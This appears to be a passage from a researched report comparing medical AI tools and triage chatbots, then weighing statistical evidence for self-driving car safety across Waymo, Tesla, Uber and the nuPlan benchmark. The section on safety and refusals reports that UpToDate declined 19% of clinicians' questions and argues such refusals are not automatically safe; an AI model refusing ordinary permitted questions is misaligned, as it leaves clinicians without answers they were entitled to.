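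Timing probably mattered as well. According to Vishwanath and colleagues' peer review file, the team collected OpenEvidence's benchmark answers in September 2025 and compared them with general models from February 2026. They put the clinicians' questions to every system in February. Feng and colleagues tested OpenEvidence in June, and the company could have improved it by then. Newer general models cannot explain the reversal, because they would have made the second study harder for OpenEvidence, and both studies included Gemini 3.1 Pro.

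Presentation may explain some of the rest. Vishwanath and colleagues copied OpenEvidence's answers from its website, and the doctors gave them their lowest mark for clarity, 2.84. If the overall mark is a plain average, OpenEvidence averaged 3.37 on the other three criteria, closer to the general models' overall marks but still below them. Feng and colleagues obtained the answers through a direct software connection and displayed every system's text in the same format, which could have reduced this disadvantage.

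Another weakness of the public benchmarks is that general models may have been trained on the questions. This cannot explain the results on the NYU questions, which were private. MedQA is also no longer informative. *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a newer OpenEvidence model answered every question correctly in September.

### Who ran the studies

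OpenEvidence helped to plan the data collection for the second study, carried it out and paid the doctors who took part. It emailed 12,000 doctors, and only 1.2% finished the study. People who like the product might have been more willing to take part, and OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy was larger among its registered users (34 points) than among other doctors (23 points), though it led in both groups. None of the researchers has an affiliation with the company, and they analysed the ratings without knowing which system was which.

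The way the doctors rated the answers is a bigger concern. They typically spent about two minutes on each comparison, and those in the main analysis saw no citations. Yet OpenEvidence's largest lead was in source quality. The doctors must have judged this from the wording of the answers, so the ratings partly measure how authoritative an answer sounds.

OpenEvidence accused the NYU team of an undisclosed conflict of interest and asked *Nature Medicine* to retract the paper. According to Spichak, the company said the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after OpenEvidence refused. Oermann replied that the team stood by the study and had disclosed relevant interests as the journal and institution required. The allegation does not show that the marks were wrong. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on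 Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) had reported the same ordering with older general models before any doctors marked the answers.

Outsiders can re-examine the second study more easily, because Feng and colleagues released all their questions, answers and ratings, while the NYU team released only sample questions. The two studies do not show that either kind of system is generally better. A hospital would learn more from a blind comparison of current versions of each system on its own doctors' questions.

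### Safety and refusals

A system can give better answers without being safer. Doctors in the NYU study also flagged harmful content and invented facts, and the systems did not differ significantly in either. But 100 questions can reveal little about rare harms. A system that gives dangerous advice in one answer out of 100 has a 37% chance of giving none in 100 answers.

The doctors could also comment on answers they marked low. The researchers sorted these comments and found 12 complaints that OpenEvidence had omitted safety-critical information, compared with three for UpToDate and two to four for each general model. This is weak evidence at most, because comments were optional and the researchers chose the categories afterwards. One of the paper's reviewers pointed to contrary evidence from NOHARM, a clinical safety test on which a specialised model narrowly beat the best general one.

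UpToDate refused 19% of the questions, while OpenEvidence and the general models refused 1% to 3%. Refusing is safe if the doctor then finds a good answer elsewhere, but the doctor may instead find a bad one. How raters score refusals can also determine the result of a comparison. If they gave each refusal the lowest mark, UpToDate's remaining answers would have averaged about 3.7, about the same as the general models.

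### How ChatGPT Health handled emergencies

When patients use a medical system themselves, no doctor checks its advice before they act on it. OpenAI released ChatGPT Health, a consumer health product, in January 2026. Days later, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex or a friend's reassurance. The system had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department.

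ChatGPT Health told patients to go to hospital in only 31 of 64 responses to clear emergencies, and in the other 33 it advised them to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The 64 responses covered only two emergencies, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The system made no such errors in 128 further responses about four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis. Its error rate across all 192 responses was 17%, so the rate depends heavily on which emergencies are tested.

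The system made the asthma errors despite identifying the relevant facts. In one explanation, it correctly described raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, then gave reasons to discount it. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the system recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how an illness is likely to develop.

ChatGPT Health can display a banner with a crisis helpline, but this safeguard also behaved erratically. For a patient who had thought about taking pills, the banner appeared in all 16 versions of the case without test results and in none of the 16 that added normal blood tests. Normal blood tests do not make suicidal thoughts less dangerous, and a safety feature protects patients only if it responds to the actual risk.

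Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, blame the test format for much of the failure to recognise asthma emergencies. The test required models to answer with a letter from A to D and didn't let them ask questions. The researchers gave five general models an asthma case 25 times in each format and counted how often the models recommended emergency care.

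| Model | Had to choose a letter | Answered in its own words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 | 25 |

This is good evidence that the format can create apparent failures. It does not show that ChatGPT Health's failures were only apparent, because the team could not use the product in Australia. When they gave models the original study's own prompts for the two emergencies, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in half of its responses. Removing the restrictions from those prompts improved some models' results and worsened others'.

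Newer general models still miss some urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports on 50 high-risk responses from each model to questions about breathing problems. The advice was not urgent enough in 4 responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 from Grok 4.1.

### Estimating the risk and deciding what to do

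Yamin and colleagues used the ChatGPT Health cases to separate two possible causes of a missed emergency. A model may fail to identify that a patient is at high risk, or it may identify the risk and still not recommend hospital. They asked a model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, and in a separate query asked only whether the patient should go to hospital.

They then looked for the probability above which the model usually said yes. The threshold formula converts that probability into the harm ratio implied by the model's choices.

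The models estimated relative risk well. Those in the main comparison all had AUCs between 0.95 and 0.99, but their decisions differed far more. This group included GPT-5-mini, the small model that ChatGPT Health reportedly ran on.

| System, with no priority stated | Emergencies sent to hospital | Other patients sent to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 48% | About 10% |
| GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94–100% | 12–28% |

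Among 64 emergencies and 512 other cases, the three larger models caught at least 29 more emergencies than ChatGPT Health and sent at most about 92 more patients to hospital needlessly. At worst, that is about three needless visits for each extra emergency caught, a trade-off most doctors would accept.

When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless visit, the share of emergencies it sent to hospital rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless visits. GPT and DeepSeek models followed such instructions closely when they could reason before answering. Some smaller models that answered without reasoning first barely changed their decisions, and Claude models adjusted in the right direction but too little. A hospital that needs a particular threshold should therefore apply it outside the model, or at least test whether the model follows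 it.

The evidence for good ranking is weaker than the AUCs suggest. All 64 emergencies are variants of the same two situations, so the figures mainly show that models rate those two above the other cases. On a larger set that also counted less clear-cut urgent cases as emergencies, the AUCs were 0.88 to 0.94. These were also written cases with the important symptoms already picked out, whereas real patients may leave those symptoms out.

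Most models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated, which makes the implied ratios harder to interpret. Suppose a model's estimate is always half the true risk, and it sends patients to hospital when that estimate exceeds 10%. A 10% threshold would imply that a missed emergency is nine times as bad as a needless visit, but the true risk at that threshold is 20%, which implies a ratio of only four.

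The choice of threshold also does not fully explain ChatGPT Health's errors. At the same rate of needless visits, it caught fewer emergencies than decisions based on GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have. The product may have weighed missed emergencies against needless visits inconsistently, or its hidden instructions may have interfered. Yamin and colleagues could not test either explanation, because OpenAI no longer offers that version and has not published its instructions. They also asked for a yes or no instead of one of four letters, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues' results suggest that changing the answer format can affect results.

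### What experts can still add

These results suggest that experts may now add more by setting priorities and thresholds than by supplying facts. General models already contain much of the information in a curated library and can search for more, but they cannot determine how many needless visits a particular hospital will accept to avoid one missed emergency. Clinicians also cannot easily predict the ratio a model will use by default.

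Models can also recommend too much care. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Cheng, 2026) reports that in 200 cases, the tests and referrals models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those doctors chose. Some of the extra tests may have been worthwhile. But a company that responded to the ChatGPT Health study by telling its model to be more cautious could easily add to such costs, so it would need to specify how much caution it wanted.

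Expert facts remain important where a general model's knowledge is patchy or out of date. In the study of breathing problems, even the best model identified all the warning signs in only 88% of high-risk responses. Experts are also needed to decide what counts as an emergency. Three doctors set the correct answers for the ChatGPT Health cases, and for half of the cases they accepted two levels of urgency.

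### Effects on patients

None of these studies measured whether patients did better. The comparisons of clinical tools measured doctors' opinions of the answers, and the triage studies measured advice to fictional patients. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak there was too little evidence to claim that any of these systems would improve patient outcomes. Rodman doubted that anyone should expect a reference tool alone to do so.

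Ramaswamy and colleagues cite a randomised study in which members of the public who consulted a language model left out symptoms and misapplied its advice even when it was correct. A system could therefore do well on written cases while patients who use it stay at home when they should be in hospital.

A useful trial would randomly assign patients to a specialised tool or to the general model it is built on, give both systems the same harm ratio, and count missed emergencies and needless visits. If the general model missed an emergency in 1% of patients and the specialised tool halved that rate, the trial would need about 4,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A third group, using the general model without a harm ratio, would show how much of any benefit came from stating the ratio.

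## Can a self-driving system be shown safe without built-in structure?

A trial comparing two medical systems needs thousands of patients because missed emergencies are rare. Fatal crashes are much rarer, so a carmaker could build an end-to-end model that drives very well and still be unable to prove it. Supporters of built-in structure say it makes safety easier to prove because engineers can test parts of the system separately instead of waiting for crashes.

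### How many miles would prove it

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. If deaths occur at a rate of r per mile, the probability of none in n miles is e^(−rn). When that probability is only 5%, a record of no deaths is good evidence that the true rate is below r. Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 gives

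r = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time, so n is about 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. One death during the test would raise n to 435 million miles, and two would raise it to 578 million.

A car that is only slightly safer than people would usually fail this test. If its death rate were 20% below the human rate, it would have a 9% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. At a tenth of the human rate, the chance would be 74%. *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, a blog post about the RAND research, acknowledges that a car ten times better than people could show it fairly quickly, but says the first cars were unlikely to be that good.

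Showing safety takes far fewer miles for less severe outcomes. The table applies the same formula to the human crash rates Waymo uses for the city streets where it operates, except for the death rate, which is national.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with no such event |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.23 | 13 million |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.68 | 1.8 million |
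| Any reported injury | 3.91 | 0.8 million |

A car that causes few injuries will probably cause few deaths, but a rare fault could kill people without affecting the injury rate much.

Kalra and Paddock's calculation also ignores everything engineers knew before the car went on the road. A researcher who revisited the problem with colleagues objects in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, that nobody would develop such a car without strong precautions. He writes that confidence in the car's safety after a safe record depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

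Suppose a car's death rate must be either a tenth of the human rate or twice the human rate. Engineers who start out 50% sure that the car has the lower rate will be 89% sure after it drives 100 million miles without a death. If earlier tests had already raised their confidence from 50% to 90%, the same drive would make them 99% sure. Those tests would have provided as much evidence as about 106 million miles of driving without a death.

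Built-in structure could help here, especially after a software change. Waymo's fleet drove about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, so at that rate even Waymo would need 16 months to drive 275 million miles with one unchanged version. No company will freeze its software for that long, so companies need some reason other than mileage to believe that a new version is at least as safe as the old one.

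### What separate tests can establish

Suppose a car hits a pedestrian only if its main perception module and a separate emergency system both miss him. The first misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the second one in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both miss one in ten million. By the 3/n rule, engineers testing the whole car would need 30 million encounters without a failure to show this rate. Testing the parts separately would take 3,000 encounters for the first and 30,000 for the second, but the engineers would also have to show that the failures are independent.

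Separate modules also make it clearer what to test. Understanding AI explains that if Waymo's engineers know which objects are in a recorded scene, they can check whether the module that combines sensor data has found them all. If they later replace only the planner, the perception test results remain valid.

This advantage shrinks when engineers train the modules together, as Waymo does. Retraining can change every module's output, much of which is now lists of numbers with no obvious meaning. Philip Koopman, an engineer who helped find the gap in the original safe-distance formula, told Yoshida in *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* that engineers need some way to "wiretap" the middle of such a system. Bosch's technology chief favours keeping perception, fusion and planning as separate blocks while training them together, but Yoshida reports that he could not explain how readable the data passed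 between them would be.

A system can be unsafe even if every module passes its own test. Suppose a perception module reports accurate positions 0.3 seconds late, which its specification allows. The planner passes its tests with a five-metre margin, but those tests use up-to-date positions. At 20 m/s a car travels six metres in 0.3 seconds, so the two modules together can cause a crash.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

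In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report shows how human assumptions built into the software contributed to the crash.

The car's radar detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was roughly 100 metres away, travelling at about 44 miles per hour, and could have stopped in half that distance with firm braking. But the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was moving steadily into the car's path.

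With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before emergency braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms, so the car began to slow only 0.2 seconds before it hit the pedestrian. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. The investigators concluded that the main cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone, and they also criticised Uber's weak safety procedures.

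The radar and lidar did detect Herzberg. A delay to filter out false alarms is reasonable if the rest of the system rarely recognizes hazards late, but here the delay was combined with late recognition, and that made it dangerous. Testing the classifier on pedestrians at crosswalks would not have revealed the problem, since the people who wrote the software and the test could easily share the assumption that pedestrians cross only there.

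### Teslas that drove through red lights

The best-documented failures of a largely end-to-end system involve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which a human driver must supervise. In October 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD. The opening notice listed six crashes, four of them causing injuries, in which a Tesla with FSD engaged had run a red light. Several violations had happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla told NHTSA it had taken action.

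A programmer could write "do not enter on red" in one line, but it is harder to determine which light applies and what colour it is. From outside, nobody can tell whether Tesla's network misidentified the lights or identified them correctly and drove on anyway. In Tempe, by contrast, investigators could list how the software classified Herzberg at each moment, because it recorded an explicit label. Mauricio Muñoz, an engineer at AI Sweden, told Yoshida that finding where something went wrong becomes "just short of impossible" in an end-to-end system.

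That difference affects how easily engineers can verify a repair. Uber's engineers could remove the assumption about crosswalks and then check that it was gone. Tesla can retrain its network on more junctions and measure whether violations become rarer, but it is harder to show that the retraining removed the cause.

Explicit rules don't guarantee compliance either. Waymo says its validation layer checks every planned path against traffic laws, yet its cars have illegally passed stopped school buses. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that violations continued after a software fix and that federal regulators are investigating whether the fix worked across nearly 2,900 robotaxis. Waymo has not published enough about the layer to show whether it lacked the rule, failed to recognise the buses or failed for some other reason.

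### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has by far the largest body of driverless data. Its September 2026 update covers more than 270 million miles through the end of June. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The previous release, which is more detailed, covers 220.6 million miles. It breaks down injury crashes by type and implies about three serious crashes, compared with 50 expected at the human rate.

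| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 340 | 13 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 139 | 73 |
| With a pedestrian | 81 | 6 |
| Single vehicle | 60 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 56 | 9 |
| With a motorcyclist | 38 | 6 |

Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault. The smallest improvement in this table is in rear-end crashes, presumably because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

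These reductions are too large to be chance, and they don't depend on Waymo's word alone. Waymo has to report its crashes to NHTSA, and outsiders can download the case numbers and repeat the calculation, though the mileage comes from Waymo. Company researchers have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, most recently for 56.7 million miles. The insurer Swiss Re also worked with Waymo on a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), that study found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries, and the reductions were still 86% and 90% when compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also concluded that the cars crash less often than people, according to the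 institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*.

The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the figures don't show that Waymo is safer than a careful driver. The figures exclude motorways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive but not for the time of day. Some of its cars were empty, so fewer people could be hurt, but airbag deployments fell by the same 82%.

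The data cannot yet support a separate claim about deaths. At the national rate, 270 million miles would produce about three deaths, and Waymo says its mileage is too low for a statistically meaningful comparison. Waymo can no longer use the zero-death test, because people have died in crashes involving its cars. One such crash happened in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo.

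Waymo also pools data from all its software versions, which is reasonable for measuring the service's record so far, but a new version needs other evidence. Koopman told Yoshida that a Waymo with an end-to-end model would be "a completely different vehicle", and that anyone who said the old safety data carried over would be making "a really suspect claim". Waymo says it assesses each release before deployment and then uses the crash record to check those assessments. Its record has stayed good across many releases, which is some evidence that the assessments work as well as that the cars are safe.

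### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla removed the safety monitors from some of its robotaxis in January 2026. In July, its head of AI reported more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). At the human crash rate for the Austin streets where Waymo operates, average drivers would have 1.3 injury crashes over that distance on average, and a 28% chance of having none. Even if Tesla's claim is true, it is therefore little evidence of safety.

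*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 24 driverless crashes in nearly 2 million miles up to September. That is about 12 per million miles, compared with 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles for American drivers in police reports. The comparison doesn't support the headline, because robotaxi companies must report any contact that causes damage, however slight, while people don't report most minor bumps to the police. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, for example, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour.

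Injuries are a better guide. Motorhead mentions one driverless crash that put someone in hospital. If that was the only crash with an injury, the record is encouraging, since over 2 million miles in Austin average drivers would have had about 6.7 injury crashes and Waymo 1.4. *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), an automatically written DoNews brief, says Tesla's first robotaxi safety report listed no injuries in 3.1 million miles. That conflicts with Motorhead's account unless the two define injuries or robotaxi miles differently. On either count, Tesla's robotaxis may be about as safe as Waymo's, but a few more injury crashes would change that conclusion.

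It is also unclear how much of this driving the software did. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator was steering the car, three of them after the monitors left. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. Tesla reported that its automated system was engaged in all five. On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether that total included miles with a human supervisor.

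Two federal inquiries opened this autumn have so far added little evidence about crash risk. One concerns a petition alleging that the robotaxis speed in school zones, which cites three links to videos and no crashes (NHTSA, 2026). In the other, NHTSA (2026) is examining how Tesla certified the Cybercab, which has no pedals or steering wheel, including whether Tesla was right to treat some safety standards as not applying to it.

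### Supervised driving

Tesla has far more data on FSD with a human driver. Electrek quotes Tesla's figure of one major collision per 5.3 million miles, against one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver, a reduction of about 88%. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, dismissed an earlier version of this comparison as "marketing puffery", objecting among other things that Tesla compares its cars with the average American car, which is more than 12 years old.

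Tesla's own figures show how much the comparison matters. *Article 39*, a document supporting Tesla's request for regulatory exemptions, compares FSD with people driving Teslas that have active safety features, and reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD, depending on the type of road. This is a much fairer test, and the effect is still substantial if it holds. However, drivers may switch FSD off when conditions become difficult.

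The effect, whatever its size, comes from the software and the driver together. Suppose FSD would cause a crash every 100,000 miles and drivers prevent 98% of them. Together they would crash once every 5 million miles, but the software alone would be far more dangerous than a human driver. Supervised data can therefore show that the product is safe as people use it, but not that the driver is unnecessary.

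Public crash reports don't supply the missing evidence. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes federal records so heavily redacted that it is unclear what the public can learn from them. Autopilot is Tesla's older driver-assistance system, so a crash listed under "Autopilot or FSD" may not involve the end-to-end model.

### What the companies say, and what they sell

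Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that no purely end-to-end system had met the company's safety standard at its scale of operation. He added that even the best AI models hallucinate, and a car cannot undo a mistake by trying again. Waymo has not published the tests behind this statement or said exactly what its standard is.

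Its rivals deny that developers must choose between a single learned model and a system that engineers can check. Ashok Elluswamy of Tesla has argued that an end-to-end network can also produce readable outputs, such as a three-dimensional map of occupied space, that engineers can use to find faults. Wayve has written of giving its models an "innate safety reflex". Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, describes its end-to-end system as interpretable and verifiable. These companies accept that somebody has to inspect the system, but a readable output helps only if it reflects what determined the steering. A network could show a pedestrian correctly on its map and still steer as if she were not there.

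Waymo, Tesla and Wayve all have money at stake. Axios points out that the industry standards Waymo wants would favour a company with 15 years of testing. Tesla's share price has benefited from optimism about its self-driving project, and Wayve raised $1 billion in 2024 with a pitch that its method was radically different. Tesla also gains a great deal if regulators accept that extra sensors are unnecessary, because a camera-only car is much cheaper to build. Nebot and Berrio Perez put the cost of Waymo's hardware at roughly ten times that of a comparable Tesla.

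### Why the fleets cannot settle it

Even perfect crash records would not show whether built-in structure makes cars safer, because Waymo and Tesla differ in too many other ways. Waymo uses lidar, radar and detailed maps as well as cameras, while Tesla's robotaxis use only cameras. Waymo's remote staff advise the car, and Tesla's sometimes drive it. The companies also operate in different areas and at different times. If Tesla had twice as many injury crashes, the cause could be camera glare, which a hand-built planner would not fix.

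The designs are also becoming more alike. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov has pointed out that "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a system, not how many parts it has. Waymo now trains its modules end to end, so its good record partly reflects that method. But its 270 million miles also include earlier designs, and Waymo does not report the mileage for each design.

Data on crash types have the same limit. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers driverless cars from every company that files federal reports, but it compares only the mix of crashes, because most companies don't publish their mileage. If junction crashes make up a smaller share for driverless cars than for human drivers, the driverless cars may crash less often at junctions or more often elsewhere.

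A fair test would put two kinds of software in identical cars and assign them to trips at random. No company has published one. Waymo could more easily provide useful evidence by reporting how often its validation layer rejects a path and how many of the rejected paths lead to a crash in simulation.

### The nuPlan planning benchmark

Simulation provides the closest thing to a controlled comparison. nuPlan, a benchmark from the self-driving company Motional, gives every planner the same map and the same list of nearby road users, taken from recordings of real traffic. Each planner drives a simulated car for 15 seconds. It scores up to 100 points for progress, comfort and keeping a safe distance, but usually gets zero if it causes a collision or leaves the road.

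*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* describes the mostly rule-based planner with which Daniel Dauner and colleagues won the 2023 competition. The planner compares 15 paths along the lane, combining five speeds with three positions within the lane. It predicts what would happen on each path, assuming that other road users keep their current speed, and picks the one with the best score. The winning version added a small neural network that adjusted the later part of the path. This brought the plan much closer to what human drivers had done but did not improve the driving score.

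Their results also show why predicting human drivers' paths is a poor test of driving. A simple learned planner predicted those paths better than any other they tested, but earned only about half the maximum score when it had to drive. A small error takes the car somewhere slightly unfamiliar, where the next error is larger. Simulations that replay recorded traffic hide some of this effect, because the other cars don't react to the simulated car. Waymo compares replay to stepping into a video and prefers simulations in which the traffic reacts.

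Learned planners have since partly caught up. *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (Yinan Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested one such planner with and without a final step in which rules choose among variations of its path. The table compares both versions with the 2023 rules run without the added network.

| Planner | Ordinary scenes, recorded traffic | Ordinary scenes, reacting traffic | Hard scenes, recorded traffic | Hard scenes, reacting traffic |
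|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 93 | 92 | 65 | 75 |
| Learned only | 90 | 83 | 76 | 69 |
| Learned, then refined by rules | 94 | 93 | 79 | 82 |

The last two rows use the same network, so the difference between them comes from the rules. The rules help in all four tests, and they help most when other cars react. The rules alone do worst in hard scenes with recorded traffic, which fits the complaint that programmers cannot foresee unusual situations. The 2023 planner cannot change lanes.

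A fully learned planner can also do well if it learns by trial and error instead of imitation. In 2025, Bernhard Jaeger and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a planner called CaRL, which scored about 91 in ordinary scenes with either kind of traffic. It chooses its path without rules while driving. People decided what to reward and which violations to penalise during training, so their knowledge shaped the planner but did not constrain it afterwards.

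The benchmark favours rules in two ways. The rule-based planner scores its options by nearly the same criteria that nuPlan uses to score planners, and it uses the same simple formula for keeping its distance as the simulated cars that react to it. A difference of a few points in the average score is also weak evidence about whether a planner will make one fatal mistake in 100 million miles. nuPlan gives every planner a finished list of road users, so it cannot test the step from camera images to that list. End-to-end systems differ most from modular ones at that step, which is also where the software in Tempe lost track of Herzberg.
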